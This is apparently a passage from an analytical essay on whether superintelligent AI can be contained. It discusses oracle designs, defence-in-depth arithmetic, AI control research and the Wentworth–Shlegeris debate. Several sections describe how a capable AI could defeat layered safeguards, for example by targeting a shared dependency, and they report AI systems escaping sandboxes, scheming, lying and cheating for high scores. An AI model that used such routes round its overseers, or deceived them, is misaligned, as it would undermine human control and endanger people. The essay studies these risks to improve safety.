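Suppose instead that a government asks the AI for a fifty-page plan to avoid a war with a neighbouring country. Officials can check the plan's facts and arithmetic and ask other experts about it, but they can't compare what happens with what would have happened without the plan. If there is no war, there might not have been one anyway, and if there is, the plan might have been good but unlucky. Each step may also look harmless while the steps together do something that nobody in the government intended.

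The plan is also a long text by an author who may be extremely persuasive. At ten bits per word, 25,000 words come to 250,000 bits, and the box with four lamps would take more than 340 years to output that much.

People can sometimes arrange a test of an AI's advice even when there seems to be no way to check it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider asking an AI which of several research proposals is most likely to succeed. Funding only the AI's choice would leave nothing to compare it with, so they suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the AI for how much better its choice does. This could work well for decisions that people make often, like awarding grants, but it is less suited to one-off decisions, like how a government should avoid a particular war.

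U2 is close to true for advice like this. However, the width of the channel matters less than U2 implies, because Lean can check a million-line proof but can't check a three-word order like "attack at dawn". Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that what people most want from a superintelligence, such as a cure for cancer or a new kind of engineering, is much more like the drug and the plan than the theorem.

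### Correct answers that are dangerous to release

An answer can also pass every check and still be dangerous. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. They come from the mathematics itself, so they were there long before any AI found them.

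The companies told the US government about the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. They decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The US National Security Agency had already described a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information, but it and two other government bodies did not yet see an immediate and widespread threat, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

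The findings are dangerous to publish because they are correct, so checking them more carefully would not have made them safer to publish. The danger also comes from other people who might use them, and it would remain even if the AI were perfectly aligned and its container had no flaws.

Whether a result is true and whether it would be dangerous to publish are separate questions. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published papers on a different kind of cryptography, based on mathematical structures called lattices. Thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* separates these papers from the undisclosed findings, which many people had confused with them amid the rumours. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a verified proof does not by itself establish what a result means for security. To find that out,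 a group of cryptographers had to compare the main attack in the papers with existing ones, and they concluded that it would need more computation than known attacks on current standards.

Some results are easy to misuse for the same reason they are easy to check. Earlier in 2026, an AI helped an Anthropic researcher find an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. As Cryptography Engineering notes, anyone can confirm such an attack by running the code on a weaker version of the system and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. But this also means that anyone could run an attack of this kind against a system that people rely on. Anthropic gave the attack to HAWK's designers in June, before announcing the result publicly.

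Keepers would have to make similar decisions about who may see an answer and how soon, and they might get some of the benefit without releasing the full answer. In the December case, the public learned mainly that it should move quickly to newer cryptography, which lacks these weaknesses. Defenders can act on that advice without knowing the mathematics, and attackers learn much less from it, although they do learn there is something to look for. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people not to ignore the warning but admitted that "we can't give you all the details yet".

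### Oracles and self-fulfilling answers

Oracle designs are meant to keep the benefits of a superintelligence while limiting its communication to answering questions, but Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom still considered them dangerous. One reason is that a system that only answers questions may still have goals. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes the argument that an oracle must have some way of selecting the very few correct beliefs from all those it could hold, and that this selection is already a goal-directed process.

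Another problem is that an oracle's answer can affect the outcome it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle that aims to give the answer most likely to come true may phrase it in a way that makes it come true. But people who ask about future dangers usually want a warning that leads someone to prevent them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated this with an oracle that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, a company makes its normal profit. If the public sees it, investors and customers react, and the company makes 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company whose normal profit is 6, a public prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. A prediction of 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5 (4.2 plus 6.3). Rewarding the oracle for accuracy would therefore favor a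 prediction of 10.5, which would raise the company's profit to 75% above normal.

Their solution is the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally and at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic judge waits to see what happens and scores it. The oracle gets a reward only on those occasions:

R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer and F is the true value. I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if people read it. S is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected true value, such as −(F − o)². Since the oracle's reward is 0 whenever people read its answer, it gains nothing by influencing them. Its best answer for the company above is 6, the profit the company would make if nobody read the prediction.

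The simulated oracle learned to do this. Its error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for public ones, because it no longer predicted how people would react. The oracle was a very small neural network incapable of plotting, so the simulation illustrates the incentive but does not test how a superintelligence would behave.

The design also works only for questions that an automatic judge can score, and the judge must be impossible to manipulate. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone must carry out the trial whenever the system hides the answer, or the oracle has no reason to be accurate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so people don't lose any real answers. The safety of both versions depends partly on alignment rather than containment, because the AI must want the reward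 its designers intended or plan in the way they intended.

### Letting the AI choose from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, depends less on the AI's goals. The keepers write a list of permitted answers, and the AI can only choose one of them. Before asking, the keepers consider what would happen if the AI chose the worst answer. If they could accept that outcome, they can act on the AI's choice without trusting the AI.

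Choosing one compound from such a list of a million takes only about 20 bits, but the right choice could save years of laboratory work. If the list contains only compounds that people know how to handle, the AI could do little worse than waste their time by choosing a useless one. This case does not fit U2 well, since the channel is wide enough for the benefit but probably not for a catastrophe.

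The main drawback of limiting an AI to a list of options is that people have to think of the options first. The AI can never tell them about something that isn't on the list. Adding a million more options does not solve this, because people must be sure that every one of them is safe.

Answers that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose the keepers believe that any 5-bit message is safe, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for half the answer each. Unless they can check the first half before asking for the second, the oracles could cooperate to produce a dangerous 10-bit message from two harmless ones. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if its goals extended beyond the current question. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require its reward to depend only on its current answer,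 so safety again depends partly on the oracle's goals.

### Drexler's narrow services

Vinge attacked Drexler's early proposal for confining superhuman machines. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) later suggested replacing the single all-purpose AI with many separate services, each carrying out limited tasks with limited time and resources. Together, these services could eventually do everything people want done, including developing new services, without any single system needing plans of its own for the world.

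Drexler's main example is translation. A translator turns one string of characters into another, and the more it knows about history, chemistry and human motives, the better its translations. He argues that such a system could be superintelligent without being an agent that pursues goals in the world. For important decisions, he expects services to offer people a range of good options with different trade-offs, because those in charge will want to keep their power to choose.

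A translation is much harder to check than a choice from a list. Someone who can't read the original can't directly tell whether the translation is faithful, although they could ask bilingual readers or a different system to check samples. Drexler can reply that an AI translator has no reason to deceive anyone, and that may well be true of one trained only to translate. But developers can't infer an AI's goals just from the task they give it.

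Letting people choose from a menu of options has the same difficulty. In Drexler's scheme, a service writes the list and people choose from it, whereas a low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list that people write. If a service offers an official three plans that all have the same hidden defect, the official still depends on the service despite being free to choose. Having independent services propose plans and criticise each other's would help, unless they made the same mistakes or cooperated.

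At Drexler's talk, one listener asked whether a system that can both learn and do everything would be more useful or more competitive than narrower ones. Drexler agreed that agents can be very useful and that many services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents. But he doubted that it made sense to train one system to do everything with a single objective, since learning organic chemistry and controlling a tennis-playing robot are different tasks. He also thought a system should offer options before taking actions that would have a large effect. His reply answers whether narrow services could be useful, but not whether companies would choose them over a broader, less restricted system.

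### Whether developers would use a box

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that developers won't keep their AI in a box even if they could. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that fifteen years ago sceptics thought nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. Companies now connect AI to the internet and let it run programs, and Microsoft and Apple promote assistants that can see a customer's email, photos and calendar. An AI that can do these things earns more than one that can't, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a company that restricted its AI to lose out to a more reckless one.

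This is broadly right about commercial products, but companies do not treat everything the same way. The two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses using models they had not released, and they say they test such models partly to learn what the models can do before release. They also gave up, at least for now, the credit that publishing a major discovery would have brought. But the NSA reportedly asked them to suspend their cryptography research, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that they appeared to be continuing it. In their statement, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

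"Usable" can easily change its meaning here. In P2, a container is usable if it lets out something people want. A company might call a container unusable because it earns less than a competitor's unrestricted product. A box that released only checked proofs would be usable in the first sense but might well be unusable in the second, because of the market rather than a flaw in the box.

Laws can give companies a reason to contain their AI. Suppose a company would earn $100 million a year from a connected AI and $60 million from a contained one. It would probably connect the AI. But if the law made the company pay for any harm, and it expected those payments to average $50 million a year for the connected AI and almost nothing for the contained one, containment would be more profitable. A government could also require containment for certain systems, so that no company would lose customers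 to a domestic competitor by complying.

Foreign competitors are harder to deal with. The joint statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing AI research, so a rule in one country could leave its companies behind without making anyone else more careful. Governments would need to agree on rules and check that others kept them. If they fail, developers might never use even an excellent container. That would be a strong reason to worry about AI, but it would not support P2, because an unused container may still have no flaw.

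## What follows if no containment is perfect

Even if C1 is true and no usable container will hold a superintelligence, the conclusion that containers are pointless also requires P4, the premise that containment that can fail is worthless. People do not usually judge protection this way. A safe that a burglar can open in an hour is worth having if a guard comes past every twenty minutes.

### What a container can provide before it fails

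Partial containment can provide four things:

- Fewer failures: the container stops some harmful attempts but not all. If an AI makes 50 attempts in a year and the container stops 45, five do harm.
- Delay: the AI takes longer to get out, so people have more time to improve its alignment, build a better container or switch it off.
- Detection: to get out, the AI has to do things it would not otherwise need to do, and its keepers may notice some of them.
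- Less damage per failure: an AI that gets out of one compartment may find itself in another, with little of value in it.

Engineers rely heavily on compartments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) explains that its magnets store around ten billion joules in total, but separate sectors isolate this energy so that a single fault could not release all of it.

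If C1 is certain, a superintelligence will escape sooner or later. That rules out the first benefit as far as the escape is concerned, but the other three remain. By P3, keepers who detect the escape will be too late to prevent it, but they can still disconnect other systems and warn the people who run power stations and hospitals.

Even if an escape would end humanity, which is when P4 is most tempting, a container that lasted ten years would give billions of people ten more years of life and researchers ten more years to work on alignment. Someone who is only 95% sure of C1 should allow for a 5% chance that some usable container would hold. P4 is true of a container that doesn't delay the harm, give more warning or reduce the damage, but C1 does not imply that every container is like this.

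### The arithmetic of layers

Developers can put several imperfect safeguards around the same AI, an approach that engineers call defence in depth. Suppose there are three, each of which misses 10% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attempts defeat all three safeguards for the same reason, such as a fault in a computer they all run on. If each safeguard still independently misses 10% of the remaining attempts, the share that gets through is

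0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

As with the group of keepers, the shared failure accounts for nearly all of this figure. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce it only to 5.0%, while halving the chance of the shared failure would reduce it to 2.6%.

Reliability engineers describe shared failures with the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher ones if the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. The table shows what this does to three safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts overall:

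| Share of each safeguard's misses that have a common cause | Attempts that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% |

With good engineering, three safeguards can be much better than one, though perhaps ten times worse than simple multiplication suggests. But those typical values are for equipment that breaks down by accident, and AI systems that check other AI systems may share far more of their failures. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. It estimates from this that a little under half of a judge's misses would have a common cause, which is close to the 50% row.

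### Safeguards against an opponent that can choose

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several layers of defence and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections although none works perfectly. It also warns that layers alone are unlikely to be enough, because they mainly prevent accidents. Unlike a virus, a contained AI might study the defences against it and wait for a lapse.

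Suppose an AI could try to escape in 1,000 ways. Three safeguards each miss 100 of them, and only one way gets past all three. An AI that picks at random has a 0.1% chance of success, which is the product of the three 10% failure rates, but an AI that knows which way works will succeed the first time. The 0.1% figure is accurate only if the attempts are random, and a capable adversary's attempts are not. The objection to containment is sound at its core because the better an AI is at finding flaws, the less its keepers can learn by multiplying failure rates.

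If the AI has to test these ways to find the one that works, a safeguard will catch most of its attempts. If its keepers shut it down after the first failed attempt, it has only that 0.1% chance of escaping. If they dismiss each alarm and restart the AI, it can eventually try every way. Three mediocre safeguards with attentive keepers could therefore be safer than three good ones whose alarms nobody investigates.

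A capable AI might also make safeguards that would otherwise fail separately fail together, by corrupting something they all depend on. Even an accident can do this. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a nuclear bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from a disintegrating aircraft. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the aircraft's break-up disabled two more, leaving one. An AI that wanted such a result could look for a similar shared dependency, perhaps an administrator with passwords to all three safeguards.

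Using more AI to guard AI may make this worse. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the errors of different AI models become more alike as the models become more capable, and a model judging other models favours those that resemble it. If one model writes the container's software, a similar one tests it and a third watches for attacks, all three may miss the same flaw. Developers would do better to combine different kinds of safeguards, such as a physical switch, a verified program and a person who has never spoken to the AI.

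One of those safeguards can be outside the container. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, an essay on their report for the think tank RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They hope to protect critical infrastructure well enough to withstand an attack by one. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the report, points out that this would also help against an AI that nobody had tried to contain. The commentary is sceptical about the details, because human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards RAND lists and improving them could take years.

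### The doomed climber

Some critics go further than P4 and argue that partial containment does harm. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make the most systematic argument of this sort in *AI Safety* (2024). They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall at some point. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her get higher first, so she may die instead of breaking an ankle.

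They apply this to AI with four premises:

- Certain Failure: a safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting as a failure anything directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- Getting Worse: the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to turn out.
- Comparison: with safety measures, people should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
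- Common Decency: people should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not provide AI safety measures. The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not help them become more dangerous.

An optimist could deny Certain Failure in the hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that it will, partly because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. They also argue that safety requires precision, which can become disproportionately harder to improve. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye, for example, can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. A powerful system can do enormous damage without such precision.

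They class containment as mitigation, meaning a way to limit the damage of a failure. They have "no quarrel with ordinary mitigation efforts" unless these speed up the development of more powerful AI, but they argue that mitigation could backfire. It may postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. It may also make the date of that failure less predictable, which is bad if the damage a failure would do grows faster and faster over time. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years before AI fails, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. A failure that is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date but does 41 units of damage on average.

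That second result assumes that damage has no ceiling. If nothing can be worse than 25 units, because everyone is dead by then, the average falls to 13 and the uncertainty is an improvement. The three philosophers accept that with a ceiling their argument would apply only up to the fatal height. They are not sure that damage from AI has a ceiling, since an AI could do worse things to people than kill them.

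They make a more important concession about climbing handles. Handles fixed to a rock face let a climber get higher before she falls, but she can also grab them on the way down, so she may hurt herself less despite falling from higher up. Containment that limits damage works the same way. If it lets an AI with twice the power reach only a quarter as much, the AI's first failure may well be milder. Getting Worse would then be false, and the argument would give no reason to reject the container.

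The argument works better against containment that only buys time, but it still assumes that developers use that time to make AI more powerful. A company that kept its AI's capabilities at the same level while it studied alignment would delay the failure without making it worse. Few companies would do this voluntarily while their competitors kept going, so the worry is realistic. But it is a reason to limit how fast AI capabilities grow as well as to contain AI.

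Critics also cannot easily combine this argument with the usual reason for P4, which is that people would not survive even the first failure. If that is true, postponing the failure cannot make it worse, and it gives people more time. The climber argument requires early failures that people survive and later ones that they may not. Someone could believe that, but they would also have to believe that a small early disaster does some good by making the big one less likely.

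Cappelen and his co-authors discuss an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, but 2,000 more people survive. So it is a mistake to judge a precaution only by the size of the first disaster. Cappelen and his co-authors agree, but reply that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. With their numbers, and leaving the city aside, sacrificing the village saves lives only if it raises the town's chance of escape by more than one in fifteen.

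### Whether small disasters are useful warnings

The lost-warnings argument is that containment stops small disasters that would have frightened people into preventing a large one. Aviation is the usual precedent, since governments adopted many of its rules only after crashes that experts had warned them about. If containment stops less skilled AIs from escaping, the first escape the public hears about may be by an AI too skilled to stop. And if a company catches its AI trying to escape, it may quietly fix the fault and carry on.

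One reply is that looking for escape attempts also produces warnings. A company without monitoring might not notice its failures, so no one would learn much from them. Another is that a capable AI with long-term plans has good reason to avoid causing obvious damage until it is likely to win. It might sabotage research or gather influence instead, and the small public disasters that were supposed to alert people might never come. Cappelen and his co-authors also admit that they have no decisive answer to the objection that a mild first failure would be too mild to make people stop.

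Engineers try to learn without waiting for disasters. Sakharov describes a cycle at the collider in which people revise their safety models after tests, anomalies and near misses as well as accidents. But this works only if the people who can act on a near miss find out about it. The lost-warnings argument is right on this point, because an AI company's safety team may lack the power to stop a project, and the public may never learn that there was a reason to stop it.

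A warning need not involve 10,000 deaths to move some politicians. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their announcement, published by Sanders's office as *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gave as a reason that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI escaping control and hacking into other companies' systems. These were real escapes, however, and nobody knows whether foiled attempts would have had the same effect. Sanders and Casar also complained that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover its breach, which suggests that better detection would have brought the warning sooner.

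A law requiring companies to report foiled attempts would preserve many of the warnings without the damage. It would not satisfy someone who believes that governments respond only to deaths, but that person has to show that the deaths would be few and that the response would be good.

### False confidence

A container can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, so dangerous AI will arrive earlier. Owners may also give a contained AI riskier work.

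Adding safeguards can lead to more failures if their owner overestimates how independent they are. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of the time, and half of each one's misses have a common cause. Using all three instead of one cuts the overall miss rate from 10% to about 5%, but an owner who assumes they are independent will think it is 0.1%. If the owner therefore runs ten times as many dangerous experiments, there will be about five times as many failures as there were with one safeguard.

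Experts make such mistakes even when nothing is trying to deceive them. When an electrical fault damaged the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008, the helium leak was substantially larger than the largest one an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. The laboratory reassessed the danger, changed its protective measures and studied the risk to people underground, rather than concluding that safety systems were a bad idea.

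Developers can similarly reduce false confidence by testing their safeguards together against people trying to beat all of them, and by publishing the results. False confidence is still a serious danger, since a company with a product to sell would rather quote a failure rate of 0.1% than one of 5%. But a container that halves failures does more harm than good only if it leads people to take more than twice the risk.

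### Three conclusions from C1

People who accept C1 draw at least three different conclusions from it, and each needs something more:

- Nobody should build a superintelligence. This requires the premise that no other method, including alignment, will make one safe enough.
- Developers should rely mainly on alignment and use containment as a supplement. This requires the premise that alignment can work, and can work better than containment.
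- Researchers should drop containment. This requires P4 and P5.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the first conclusion, which is the message of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they write that alignment could work in principle, whereas boxing an unaligned AI and still getting good results from it could not. Their case against building superintelligence therefore depends on how hard alignment is in practice. A review on the legal and security website Lawfare says they leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. C1 does not settle whether a takeover would succeed either, since an escaped AI still has to defeat everyone outside.

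The Sanders and Casar bill would turn the first conclusion into law. Sanders presented it on September 23, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders said in December that he would revive it when the new Congress meets in January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts this permanent ban with OpenAI's idea of gradually raising the limits on AI as safety techniques improve.

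C1 supports only part of the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. C1 is about AI that far exceeds those abilities, so a ban on the weaker kind needs another justification, perhaps that it would soon lead to the stronger. The bill's sponsors still give containment a role. Tom's Guide reports that the new department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet.

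Bostrom draws the second conclusion. He recommends limiting what an AI can do only as a supplement to shaping what it wants. If there is a 20% chance that alignment fails, and a container would prevent disaster in half of those cases, the container lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. If C1 is certain, the container cannot hold a misaligned superintelligence permanently, but it may still give people enough time or warning to prevent the disaster in some other way.

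If we relied on alignment alone, our methods might also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques and found that the three least demanding to use, which all fit into the way companies already train AI, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if an AI behaved well in training but generalised from it in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and other controls on an AI that may be misaligned. They consider those controls promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques they compared.

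Containment is a useful supplement only if developers can build it. *Option control*, an essay on limiting what an AI is able to do, observes that if an AI had no option with a real chance of leading to takeover, its motives would not matter for takeover risk. But people who discuss alignment often assume that nobody could limit a superintelligence so tightly. The essay traces the strongest version of this view to the claim that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one. If that is true, developers would have to align one superintelligence well enough to trust it before they could contain another.

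If a container can provide delay, detection or less damage, then P4 is false and the third conclusion loses its support. Someone could still argue that containment has some value but researchers would achieve more by working on something else. That claim about priorities depends a good deal on P5 and on which AI systems need containing.

### Whether the objection has diverted effort

The objection may have led people to neglect containment, even though its conclusion doesn't justify neglecting it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that the AI often won in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, and suggests that this "may have helped" convince the early AI safety community that containment was a dead end and that they should work on alignment instead. Vermeer and Heitzenrater complain of "inevitability and fatalism" in discussions of superintelligence, and *Option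 control* describes a similar assumption.

All of this is testimony, and none of these writers counts the researchers, grants or papers that containment lost. The first says only that the games may have helped. Participants in the early debates do not all remember them the same way. Some recall general agreement that a box would not hold for long, but no agreement on whether to build one in the meantime. Companies also had commercial reasons to connect their AI to the internet, whatever they thought of the objection. Some people kept working on containment throughout, from the 2012 study of oracles to the 2017 guidelines and Moon and Varshney's 2026 proofs.

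## Containing AI systems weaker than a superintelligence

Suppose a company wants to contain an AI that writes software better than most engineers but still bungles jobs that a new employee could handle. C1 covers only superintelligence, so it doesn't apply to this AI. A critic may be right that a superintelligence would get out of any container, but to reject this container too, the critic needs P5, the premise that superintelligence is the only AI worth containing.

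### When the gap is small or uneven

An AI that is only about as good as its keepers at finding flaws in its containment might still escape, as human prisoners sometimes do, but its keepers could hope to find many of the flaws first and to recognise an escape attempt. They can also narrow any gap in ability by getting better tools, without changing the AI.

The gap in ability between an AI and its keepers is rarely the same for every task. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, as saying that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that they find hard. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. An AI might therefore be far ahead of its keepers at finding faults in a large program,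 but have no advantage over someone who only has to inspect a circuit with four lamps or turn a physical key. Its keepers would do well to rely on simple safeguards of this kind.

The main proposal for containing AI systems weaker than a superintelligence is AI control. Developers assume that an AI may be working against them, and they limit and check what it does with help from people and from weaker AI systems that they trust more. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the best-known escape of 2026, although keeping up with more capable AI will take further investment.

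The AI systems that broke out of their sandboxes in 2026 were not superintelligent, so there is clearly a period, though it may be short, in which AI is dangerous but not yet far more capable than the people containing it. This makes it hard to believe that AI will go from harmless to superintelligent almost at once, as Vinge imagined, which would have made P5 more plausible. thezvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year. If that happens, containers for weaker systems might not be useful for long.

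### Wentworth's case against control research

A better reason to neglect weaker systems is that they may carry little of the total risk. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) divides the future into two stages. The first brings "early transformative AI", which is at roughly human level and can greatly speed up research. The second brings superintelligence, which Wentworth expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has already solved some hard alignment problems. Control researchers hope to use early AI to solve those problems, so they want to stop it from scheming, which means deliberately deceiving people in pursuit of its own goals.

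Wentworth thinks containing early AI guards against the wrong failure. In the scenario he considers most typical, the early AI is not scheming. A company asks it how to align a superintelligence, and it produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test the answer, because that would mean building a superintelligence. The company's alignment team, which has only worked on weaker AI, misses the mistake, and the company goes ahead. A perfect container around the early AI would not help, because the dangerous output is the research the company asked for.

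Relying on an AI's research can fail in many ways. The AI may flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for ideas they already like. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, it may offer reassurances with subtle holes in them, since convincing a few particular people is much easier than solving the problem. Company leaders may only want to look responsible, or a large organisation may simplify a good solution until it no longer works. Even if someone correctly establishes that the AI is not scheming, its research may still be wrong.

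A reader asked Wentworth whether an AI making real breakthroughs in physics would still produce slop about alignment. He thought it would, because people can check the breakthroughs but have no good way to check alignment work. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so if the evaluators all share a mistaken belief, the AI learns to repeat it. He pointed out that AI already does best in mathematics and programming contests, where checking is easiest.

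None of this defends P5. In a footnote, Wentworth calls 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that an early AI schemes successfully, and most people would want protection against even a 2% chance of catastrophe. He claims that most of the danger lies elsewhere and that researchers should therefore mostly work on other problems.

### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group known for its work on control, called Wentworth's criticism a reasonable account of the limits of control, but did not think it showed that control should get less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He thought it was "quite robustly good" to stop scheming early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, though his group had mostly studied how to prevent catastrophes. Honest slop, meaning poor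 work from an AI that isn't scheming, is still outside his definition, so Wentworth's criticism stands on that point.

Shlegeris gave no figure for how much control reduces the risk. He said an estimate would require detailed forecasts, such as whether escaped AIs might push developers into building a superintelligence they could not control. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither of them had really argued against the other's main point. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

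Slop and scheming may also be hard to separate. Another participant in the discussion argued that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AI was also scheming, and deliberate mistakes are certainly easier to hide in a field where honest ones are hard to spot. Wentworth agreed in principle, but said that slop would be by far the bigger obstacle if both problems stayed at their current levels.

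Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He thinks out-of-control AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. If he is right, the first stage is more dangerous than Wentworth supposed. But an AI can lie to get a high score without plotting to take over, and such lying also fits Wentworth's account of what training rewards.

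Shlegeris and his colleagues concede that control works only if the most capable AI is not too far ahead of the people and weaker AIs checking it. They expect control to fail against a "wildly superintelligent" AI, which they think nobody could make safe without alignment or something like it. They want companies to avoid building one for as long as weaker AI can do what is needed. Shlegeris thinks control would probably still reduce the risk from a "moderately superintelligent" AI, though he admits the term is vague. The leading advocates of containing weaker systems therefore accept something close to C1.

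### A model with two stages

One reader of the exchange liked Wentworth's two stages but wanted numbers. Let r1 be the risk of catastrophe in the first stage, and r2 the risk in the second stage for a world that has survived the first. Then

chance of survival = (1 − r1)(1 − r2)

The reader set r1 at 10% and r2 at 99%, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, or just under 1%. Now suppose that a billion dollars could either halve the first risk or cut the second from 99% to 98%:

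- Halving the first risk gives 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095.
- Cutting the second risk gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.

Spending the money on the second stage adds 0.009 to the chance of survival, 18 times the 0.0005 from spending it on the first. This supports Wentworth's ranking. The reader still concluded that both were worth billions, since so much is at stake.

The reader chose these two improvements because each roughly doubles the odds of surviving its stage, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1 in the first and from 1 to 99 to 2 to 98 in the second. But nobody knows whether the same money would double both. Suppose that containing early AI is fairly tractable and aligning a superintelligence is not, so that a billion dollars would cut the first risk from 10% to 1% but the second only from 99% to 98.9%:

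- Cutting the first risk gives 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.
- Cutting the second risk gives 0.9 × 0.011 = 0.0099.

Alignment and containment are now equally good uses of the money, and if alignment were any harder, containment would be better. So knowing that most of the risk comes in the second stage is not enough to rank them. We also need to know how much the same effort would reduce each risk.

The second stage limits what containment can achieve, however tractable containment is. Removing the first risk completely would raise the chance of survival to only 1%, because the second stage would still carry a 99% risk. The table shows how the comparison changes if the second stage is less deadly. The first risk is 10% throughout, and the money doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it is spent on.

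| Second-stage risk | Survival with no extra spending | Money goes to the first stage | Money goes to the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47% | 60% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 90% | 87.7% |

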